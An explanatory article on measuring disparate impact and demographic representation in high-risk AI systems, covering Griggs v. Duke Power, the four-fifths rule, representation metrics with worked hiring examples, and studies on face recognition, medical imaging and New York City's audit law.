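# Measuring and reducing disparate impact and unequal demographic representation in high-risk AI systems

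## What is disparate impact, and which AI systems are tested for it?

Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a rule or model that looks neutral affects a protected group unequally, whether or not anyone intended it. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact grew out of American employment law, where judges first applied it to diploma requirements and aptitude tests. Regulators, auditors and software developers now apply it to AI systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who gets public benefits.

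Disparate impact differs from disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because they belong to a protected group, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. If an employer gives every applicant the same test and women fail it far more often than men, the test has a disparate impact. Whether that breaks the law depends largely on how the test relates to the job.

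### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three-step test

Disparate treatment and then disparate impact occurred at a Duke Power generating station in Draper, North Carolina, the subject of the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. This was open disparate treatment. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against discrimination at work, took effect, the company dropped the racial rule but required a high school diploma of anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. New employees who wanted to work outside Labor also had to pass two aptitude tests, with cutoffs that about half of all high school graduates would have missed.

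These requirements did not mention race. Yet in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate by Duke Power, which even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. The US Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, but it ruled for the workers because it reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. The law therefore also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show that they were related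 to the job. Duke Power could not show this, because it had never seriously studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and employees without either had continued to do the work satisfactorily. The ruling did not require equal results, and employers may still use tests to choose better qualified applicants if the tests measure fitness for the job.

Lawyers disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) describes the prevalent view, which is that the doctrine is a way to catch discriminatory intent that nobody could prove directly. On a broader reading, which has some support in *Griggs*, it also removes barriers left by past discrimination, whether or not anyone now intends harm.

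Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII through section 105 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. Under the amended text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a claim can go through three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
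3. If the employer manages this, the person complaining can still win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

The statute does not specify how large the disparity must be; the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from 1978. The statute also does not define the alternative in step three, beyond referring to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes it as an available practice that has less disparate impact and still serves the employer's legitimate needs. Work on AI usually calls this a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Business necessity is a defense to disparate impact but not to intentional discrimination.

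Some claims about human judgment have failed because step one requires a "particular employment practice." In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that leaving decisions to individual managers' discretion did not amount to one practice common to some 1.5 million workers. Kim and Eisler argue that an algorithm is easier to challenge because it applies the same criteria to everyone and an investigator with access can rerun it on altered inputs. They cite litigation against Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies. In 2025 a federal court called Workday's AI recommendation system a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that the company must face claims over how its software weeded out applicants. Many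 scholars think the doctrine fits algorithms badly, and Kim and Eisler concede that its advantages have yet to show up in court, which they attribute to rejected applicants rarely seeing how the system treated anyone else. American courts still hear disparate impact claims, although JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* reports that a non-binding Justice Department opinion declared the EEOC's approach to enforcing the doctrine unlawful in June 2026.

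### Why removing race and sex from the data is not enough

Deleting race and sex from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is not enough to avoid a disparity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of résumés with gender and ethnicity left out, and explains that other details, such as where an applicant lives, can carry the same information.

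Such a detail is a proxy, a variable that carries information about group membership without naming it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies, and adds that the length of a person's credit history can stand in for age. Several features may also act as a proxy together even if none does alone. A feature can also look harmless on average but reveal some people's group membership. Most women's résumés do not mention captaining a women's football team, but a résumé that does is almost certainly a woman's. Sharma points out that a complex model can pick up on such values. Sharma also treats decisions based on proxies as a possible form of disparate treatment, so the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact is less sharp for models than it was at Duke Power.

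Datasets vary greatly in how well the remaining data predict a protected characteristic. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess a protected characteristic from everything else in a dataset. On Adult, a popular research dataset about income, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.93 for sex. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.) On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, the AUC for race was only 0.69.

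Proxies let a model tell groups apart, but the usual explanation for why it then favors one of them is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that developers score it against. Labels often record someone's past decision. If Duke Power had trained a hiring model on the people who held jobs in its better departments before 1965, every example of a successful employee would have been white. Arrest records raise a similar problem. Ceccon and colleagues note that police concentrate on poorer neighborhoods, so the records reflect where officers went as well as who committed crimes.

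To measure the effect of wrong labels, Ceccon and colleagues relabeled a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, then tested the model on unaltered data. Before the change, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap rose to 21 points after the change, and to 55 when they relabeled all the high-earning women. On Compas and an employment dataset called Folktables, the two datasets with the weakest proxies for group membership, even the most extreme relabeling made no statistically significant difference to the gap. This is probably because a model with little information about group membership applies what it learns from the wrong labels to both groups. On these two datasets, its ability to recognize positive cases fell for the advantaged group as well. All these figures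 depend on the test data's original labels, which may themselves have been biased.

The third common explanation is that the training data contain too few examples from some groups. A model with few examples from a group mostly fits the patterns of everyone else, so it misjudges the smaller group wherever the same features mean something different there. This explanation is plausible and often repeated, but Ceccon and colleagues found only limited support for it. Removing 80% of the women from the Adult training data widened the gap only from 8 points to 9. Removing all of them widened it to 21, about as much as mislabeling a fifth of the high earners had. In five of their eight comparisons, leaving out the disadvantaged group entirely had no significant effect. However, most of their datasets were tables of personal attributes, and the result may not carry over to faces or voices, where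 groups can differ in the raw signal.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A high-risk system is an AI system used where errors seriously affect people's rights or chances. The European Union's AI Act turns this into a legal category, and as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain, most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems inside it. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways in. A system may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law; Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, names the rules on toys, machinery and medical devices among those that count. Or its purpose may appear on a list, the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas. These are the entries that matter most for disparate impact:

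| Area | Typical uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Hiring and work | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Credit | Judging creditworthiness and setting credit scores, except to detect fraud |
| Public benefits | Judging eligibility; granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming benefits |
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, detecting cheating in tests |
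| Policing | Estimating a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Health | Judging eligibility for public healthcare, pricing health and life insurance, ranking emergency patients |

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

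AI systems outside this list can also have unequal effects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes in its recitals that bias can be a danger in systems that are not classed as high-risk, such as tools that assess applications for public permits and licenses, where it can effectively shut some groups out of public services. Title VII has no list of technologies and covers a diploma requirement on the same terms as a neural network.

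### The data, the outputs and a worked example

An assessor can check whether each group's share of such a system's dataset matches its share of the people the system will be used to assess. The assessor can also measure how favorable decisions and errors are distributed across groups. A good result on the data does not guarantee a good result on the outputs. For example, a hiring dataset may contain men and women in the right proportions while its labels reflect the preferences of earlier managers.

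To study outputs, an assessor compares each decision with the truth about the person. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. In hiring, a true positive is a qualified applicant the model selects, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant it selects. A false negative is a qualified applicant it rejects, and a true negative is an unqualified applicant it rejects. "Positive" refers to the model's answer, which may be good or bad for the person. A false negative harms a job applicant, but in a police risk score, "positive" normally means that the model flags someone as dangerous, so the false positive does the harm.

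Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 480 | 128 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 120 | 32 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 80 | 48 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 320 | 192 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 400 |

The model selects 560 people from group A and 176 from group B. Among the applicants, 600 in group A and 160 in group B are qualified, so the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the predicted property, is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Because of this difference, even a model that made no mistakes would select a larger share of group A.

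Real datasets also show such gaps. In the data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31% of the men in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the women. In a German credit dataset they used, 73% of people over 25 counted as good risks, compared with 58% of younger people. These figures are accurate only if the labels are. The invented example assumes for now that we know who is qualified, but no employer knows this for every applicant. A company learns how the people it hired turned out, but rarely learns what became of the rest.

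## How is demographic representation in training data measured?

Assessors measure demographic representation by counting the people from each group in a dataset and comparing the counts with a standard. The standard may be the make-up of a population, an equal split between the groups, or a minimum number of people in each. A dataset can meet any one of these and fail the other two. Measures of data are much rarer than measures of models. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computer scientists had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles, and found that only 16% assess the data or other input. Of the 367 fairness measures among them, 87.5% assess the model or its output.

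### Distance from a reference population

Suppose the company in the hiring example trained its model on 10,000 past applications from four ethnic groups, W, X, Y and Z. An assessor compares the ethnic makeup of the applicants with that of a reference population, which here is everyone of working age in the region.

| Group | Share of reference population | Share of data | People in data | Representation ratio |
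|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 70% | 7,000 | 1.40 |
| X | 30% | 20% | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| Y | 15% | 8% | 800 | 0.53 |
| Z | 5% | 2% | 200 | 0.40 |

The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the reference population, so a ratio of 1 means the shares match. Group Z has a ratio of 0.4, so the dataset contains 40% as many people from Z as a proportional dataset of the same size would. The ratio is easy to read and shows which groups are underrepresented, but it doesn't give an overall score for the dataset.

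The total variation distance combines the gaps for all groups into one number between 0 and 1. To compute it, the assessor adds up the absolute differences between each group's share of the dataset and its share of the population, then halves the total. In this example, the distance is (20 + 10 + 7 + 3) ÷ 2 = 20 percentage points, or 0.20. A fifth of the records would have to be replaced with records from other groups for the dataset to match the population. Small groups hardly affect the distance. Replacing all 200 people from Z with people from W would raise it only to 0.22.

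The Kullback-Leibler divergence also summarizes the mismatch in one number. For each group, the assessor multiplies the data share by the natural logarithm of the representation ratio, then adds up the results:

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.67 + 0.08 × ln 0.53 + 0.02 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.086 nats

(Nats are the unit for natural logarithms.) The divergence is zero when the shares match and has no fixed upper limit, so 0.086 means little on its own and is mainly useful for comparing datasets. The divergence also depends on direction. Swapping the two sets of shares in the same table gives 0.094. The difference is much larger when a group is missing altogether. Without Z, the formula above gives an unremarkable 0.13, while the swapped version is infinite. An assessor who reports a divergence should therefore state its direction.

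### Which population to compare with

All three measures depend on the reference shares, which the assessor has to choose, so the same 200 people in the data can give different ratios. If Z makes up 5% of residents but only 2% of applicants, its ratio is 0.4 against residents and 1.0 against applicants. If the company plans to use the model at a new site where 10% of applicants come from Z, the ratio is 0.2.

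The best reference for predicting how well the model will work is the people it will judge. Past applicants are a good stand-in if future applicants are similar. However, a comparison with applicants cannot show that something kept people from applying. If the company is known for turning away members of Z, few of them will apply, and the data will still match the applicants. A comparison with residents would show that members of Z are missing. The diploma figures in *Griggs* were similarly broad, covering the men of North Carolina and not just those who sought a transfer at Duke Power. But a comparison with residents can also mislead. If a job requires a nursing license, comparing the data with all adults mixes the employer's effect with that of nursing schools. It often makes sense to report the comparisons with both applicants and residents.

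Geography raises the same problem. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites an investigation of American studies that trained clinical models. It found that 71% of the studies included patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed no patients to any study. A dataset from one of these studies could match a Boston hospital's patients exactly and still be a poor match for patients in Montana. The EU AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates this requirement into a check for representation gaps, without a numerical threshold.

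### Proportional and equal representation

Some measures need no reference population because they compare the dataset with an even split. The most common is entropy, which the assessor computes by multiplying each group's share by the natural logarithm of that share, adding up the results and dropping the minus sign. With four groups, entropy is highest when each has 25%, at ln 4, or 1.39. The company's data have an entropy of 0.85. Dividing this by the maximum gives an evenness of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assessor can instead raise *e* to the power of the entropy to get an effective number of groups. The result here is 2.3, so the data are about as diverse as a dataset with 2.3 groups of equal size.

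The reference population in the example has an evenness of only 0.82, so a dataset with the same proportions would also score 0.82. A dataset with 2,500 people from each group would have perfect evenness, but its total variation distance from the population would be 0.30, which is worse than the 0.20 of the actual data. An assessor who asks for "balanced" data should specify whether that means equal group sizes or the same proportions as the population.

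A proportional dataset is best for estimating averages, such as the model's error rate across everyone it is used on. An equal dataset gives the model the same number of examples from each group and lets the assessor measure errors in each group with similar precision.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two approaches on census records from California. They trained one model to predict income on a sample that kept the state's proportions of age, sex and race, and another on a sample that favored people with unusual combinations of characteristics. The second model's mean squared error was about 5% higher, but its predictions differed less between White people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the disparity was 0.16 for the second model and 0.24 for the first. This trade-off is hard to attribute to racial composition alone, because the second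 sample favored unusual people of every race. A smaller difference between predicted incomes also does not necessarily mean the predictions are more accurate, since the groups' actual incomes may differ.

There are many more measures of evenness, but most give similar results. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, applied ten of them to 20 datasets of facial expressions. Apart from two measures, the rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88. One exception was the number of groups present, which changes if a single person from a new group is added. The other was the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest group divided by that of the smallest, which is 35 in the hiring data. This ratio is misleading when a dataset has only one group. JAFFE, a collection of photographs of Japanese women, scores as perfectly balanced by sex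 because its largest group is also its smallest.

### Coverage

Coverage means having at least a minimum number of examples from every group that matters, including intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics, such as Black women. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares coverage with a rule that the smaller of two groups must be at least 80% as large as the other. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women, that rule requires at least 445 women, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100 women, however many men there are. Coverage is therefore easier to achieve than the 80% rule when a group is also small in the population.

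Intersectional groups need their own counts because totals for a single attribute, such as sex, can conceal gaps. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) lists the make-up of a chest X-ray dataset whose training portion has 66,760 entries. These are split almost evenly by sex, with 51% for men, but 25,141 are for White men and 1,221 are for Asian women. None are for anyone under 18. Women outnumber men among Black patients, while the opposite is true among White patients. The validation portion, which developers use to tune a model, has 1,295 entries, only two of which are for Asian men.

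The number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are combined, and two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands already make 54. To keep the list of gaps short, an assessor can report only the broadest groups that fall below the threshold, which *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) calls maximal uncovered patterns. For example, if a dataset has too few Asian people overall, the assessor reports that gap without also listing Asian women and Asian men.

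It also matters how many people in each cell have the outcome that the model predicts. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) built a test set from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The aim was to include equal numbers of healthy and sick patients of each sex and age band for every condition. The researchers had to drop pneumonia because the whole collection contained only five positive cases in men aged 80 or over. They also merged the two oldest age bands.

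How high should the threshold be? Shahbazi and colleagues report a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 people per minority group, but add that the right number depends on the application. For measuring error rates, this is too low. Suppose that 40 of the 200 people from group Z are qualified, and that the model correctly selects 80% of them. This share is the true positive rate. Its 95% margin of error is roughly

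1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.12

so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. If the same fraction of group W is qualified, W has 1,400 qualified people and a margin of about 2 points. A proportional dataset would not solve the problem. It would have 500 people from Z, 100 of them qualified, and a margin of 8 points. Getting down to 5 points would take about 250 qualified people from Z, or 1,250 people in total. And this assumes that the company can test the model on everyone. If it keeps only a fifth of the data for testing, about eight qualified people from Z remain.

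### Favorable labels in each group

The measures so far count people without using their labels. The simplest way to compare labels is to subtract the percentage of one group with favorable labels from the percentage of another. If the training data have the same base rates as the original hiring example, 60% in group A and 40% in group B, the gap is 20 percentage points.

An assessor can use Cramér's V when there are more than two groups or labels. It measures the association between group and label on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups A and B it is 0.18, a medium association by the thresholds that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give. They also recommend looking at specific combinations of group and label. If labels were unrelated to group membership, about 217 people in group B would have the label "qualified", but only 160 do, which is 26% fewer.

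None of these numbers shows whether the groups really differ or the labels are wrong. To find out, an assessor needs outside evidence, such as a second, more careful assessment of a sample of applicants.

### From composition to error

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into noise, bias and variance to work out when a shortage of examples should lead to more mistakes about that group.

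Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. If two applicants have identical résumés but only one is qualified, no model that reads résumés can get both right. Bias, which here is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice, is systematic error that arises when a type of model cannot fit the pattern in a group. For instance, a model that draws only straight lines will misjudge a group in which the true relationship is curved. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one particular sample, when another sample of the same size would have produced a different model. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. (For yes-or-no predictions some terms need a correction, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck.)

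More data reduce variance but leave noise alone. Chen and colleagues model this with a curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group and δ is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. In an invented example, α is 1, β is 0.5, and δ is 10% for group W and 15% for group Z. With 7,000 examples from W and 200 from Z, the error rates are 11% and 22%. If the company collects another 6,800 examples from Z, the error rate for Z falls to 16%. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 5, and those 5 points will remain however much data the company collects for both groups. To reduce the gap further, the company would need more informative variables or a more suitable type of model.

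Real data behave somewhat like this. On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000. But when they extrapolated to unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates remained. This may help explain why the gap widened by only a point when Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from Adult. The full dataset has over 30,000 records, so there was probably little variance left to reduce.

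Some of the remaining gap seems to come from noise. Among executives and managers, the model wrongly classed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men as low earners. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, recording more detail about managers' jobs would help more than adding more women to the data.

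A group's share of the data is also a poor predictor of its error rate. In an experiment on predicting deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate even though they made up 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. A model can have a low error rate for a small group partly because it can apply what it learns from other groups. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models for two groups, error rates rose in both because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

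The effect of missing examples also depends on how close they are to the boundary between classes. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers were trained to tell whether a point lay inside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters deleted the training points around one ear, the classifiers missed 54% of the cat's points in that area, compared with under 5% overall. When they deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there was only about 4% worse. By analogy, a lack of borderline applicants probably harms a hiring model more than a lack of obviously strong or weak ones, and counting the people in each group cannot show which kind of applicant is missing.

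### Faces and medical images

The best-known evidence on representation comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so the researchers built a new one balanced by sex and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in the new set, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. This clearly shows that an unbalanced test set can hide errors. It is weaker evidence about training data, because the researchers could not see what the companies had trained on.

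The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test in 2019, covering 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Rates of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Many algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces than for White ones, but some algorithms developed in China did not. This suggests that training data contribute to the difference, although NIST did not examine them either.

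In medical imaging, researchers can control the demographic composition of the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on chest X-rays with different shares of women and found that diagnosis became less accurate for whichever sex was underrepresented. Later results are mixed. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which accuracy on women's images stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data rose.

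Studies that only observe existing datasets are harder to interpret. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did better on men than on women in all three datasets with the necessary records, and worst on patients under 40. This group made up 19%, 32% and 6% of the three datasets, and the model's F1 scores for it were 0.44, 0.62 and 0.34, so the model did best on young patients where they were most common. The paper attributes the poor results to under-representation. But F1, which combines precision with the share of sick patients found, tends to be lower where a disease is rare. Young people generally have fewer chest diseases, so the model might have scored worse on them even if all age groups had been equally represented.

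### When rebalancing closes a gap

Alloula and colleagues tested whether a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy. They took models already trained on a mixed dataset and trained them further on 11 versions of the data, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total the same. They used chest X-rays, photographs of skin and online comments, and split the data by sex, age, ethnicity and technical features such as the angle of the X-ray. For some splits, the share made no difference. For example, the chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left out that source.

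Which splits mattered could be predicted from how differently the model represents the two groups internally. The usual explanations did not predict this, since groups that had been scarce in the original data, or on which the model had done badly, did not reliably gain from a larger share. In a simple experiment with handwritten digits, a model that sorts digits into odd and even can learn from red digits and then handle green ones, because color is irrelevant to the task. If it learns only from the digits 0 to 4, it does badly on 5 to 9.

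Alloula and colleagues again use the total variation distance to measure the separation, this time applying it to the model's internal representations of people with the same true label. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. A distance of 0.02 therefore limits the change to 4 percentage points plus any change in overall accuracy. The proof applies when the developer retrains only the final layer, but experiments with full retraining showed the same pattern.

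Alloula and colleagues then tried the measure on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across groups by about 3 points. A developer could use the measure to decide where to spend a data collection budget. These results do not show that demographic balance is unimportant, because the models had already been trained on over a million images and the racial categories were coarse. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could use the finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups.

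Developers can rarely swap one person for another from the same source. They add whatever data they can find, which can differ in many ways from what they have. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using records from intensive care units in 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. Raising a racial group's share of the data did not reliably make the model more accurate for that group, and neither did adding more of its members. Adding data from the best hospital choice raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points on average, while the worst choice lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always lowered it for patients in the category "Other". Some of these changes may be due to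 chance, since each test used 400 patients and some groups made up only 2% of a hospital's records.

The outcome rate was a better guide than the group's share of the data. Tan and colleagues compared the percentage of a group predicted to have the outcome with the percentage who had it. When new data brought the two closer, accuracy for minority groups tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts an outcome for 30% of a group when only 20% have it must be wrong for at least 10% of the group. Developers can still check these rates before adding a new data source. The rates also explain how data from a hospital with many Black patients can make a model worse for Black patients elsewhere, if the outcome is far more or far less common among that hospital's Black patients.

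## How is disparate impact computed from a model's decisions?

To measure disparate impact, an assessor counts how many people in each group applied and how many of them received the favorable decision. The second number divided by the first is the group's selection rate. In the hiring example, the model selects 560 of the 1,000 applicants from group A, or 56%, and 176 of the 400 from group B, or 44%. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

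0.44 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.786

The ratio is just under the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the model selected four more people from group B, the ratio would be 0.804. Demographic parity, which means equal selection rates, would take 48 more.

The calculation needs only the decisions and each person's group. It doesn't use the label, so an employer can compute the ratio without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether the model picked the right people.

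### Differences, ratios and odds

An assessor can also subtract one selection rate from the other, which here gives 12 percentage points. Another option is to compare the odds of selection, which are the number of people selected divided by the number rejected. The odds are 560 ÷ 440 ≈ 1.27 for group A and 176 ÷ 224 ≈ 0.79 for group B. Dividing B's odds by A's gives an odds ratio of 0.62.

These measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that 95% of group A and 90% of group B pass a background check. The impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths. But 5% of A and 10% of B fail, so people in B are twice as likely to fail. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio generally changes when an analyst counts rejections instead of selections. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, going from 0.47 to 2.1, so it expresses the same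 gap either way. However, an odds ratio of 0.47 is easily misread as meaning that people in B are about half as likely to pass, when they are about 95% as likely.

The impact ratio also depends on how selective the process is. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare a process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. Only the first has a ratio below four-fifths, yet closing the gap would mean 5 more hires per 1,000 Black applicants in the first process and 170 more in the second.

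| Selection rates | Difference in points | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% and 44% | 12 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| 95% and 90% | 5 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| 90% and 73% | 17 | 0.81 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

The impact ratio cannot fall below 0.8 if every group's selection rate is at least 80%. If everyone in group A and 80% of group B pass a test, the test satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though everyone who fails comes from B. For a check that most people pass, the rejection rates are usually more informative. All these measures can be calculated from the selection rates, so readers can work out whichever they need if the assessor publishes the rates and the counts.

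### The four-fifths rule as written in 1978

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued the four-fifths rule in the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the wording reprinted in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), federal agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate of any group. They generally treat a rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate, but not if it is above.

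The Guidelines list exceptions to this general rule in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual set of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has not kept records and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

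The hiring example shows how recruitment affects the impact ratio. If a recruiting drive brings in 100 more applicants from group B and the model selects 20 of them, the model selects more people from B overall, but B's selection rate falls to 39% and the impact ratio falls to 0.70. If the company instead deters 100 people from B whom the model would have rejected from applying, B's selection rate rises to 59%, the highest of any group, although the model selects no more people from B.

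Under the Guidelines, the result of the whole selection process also matters, and that process can include several stages. If a model and then an interview panel each select people from B at 0.85 times the rate for A, both stages satisfy the rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which does not. A later stage can also offset a disparity in the model's decisions. When the whole process showed no adverse impact, the agencies usually did not expect the employer to examine its parts. They made exceptions for criteria such as height requirements and others that courts had found unrelated to similar jobs.

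Watkins and Chen trace the 80% figure to guidance that California issued in 1972, and found no official explanation for it. By one account, some of the people working on the guidance wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's consultants could not run one in every case. The federal agencies needed a shortcut too, because the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year, by one 1978 estimate. The agencies explained at the time that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to focus on serious discrepancies.

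### New York City's rules

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to compute selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The employer must publish the results, but the tool doesn't have to meet a minimum impact ratio. A state audit in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

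The notice includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.98 by sex and 0.84 by race or ethnicity, but 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of only 17 Native American women, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. The published summary must then justify the omission and still give the category's size and selection rate.

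Auditors may also combine data from several employers, which can create a disparity that doesn't exist at any of them. Suppose one employer selects 80% of its applicants and another selects 20%, each with the same rate for groups A and B. If three-quarters of A and a quarter of B apply to the first employer and the rest apply to the second, the combined selection rates are 65% for A and 35% for B, a ratio of 0.54. Combining data can also hide a disparity that exists at individual employers.

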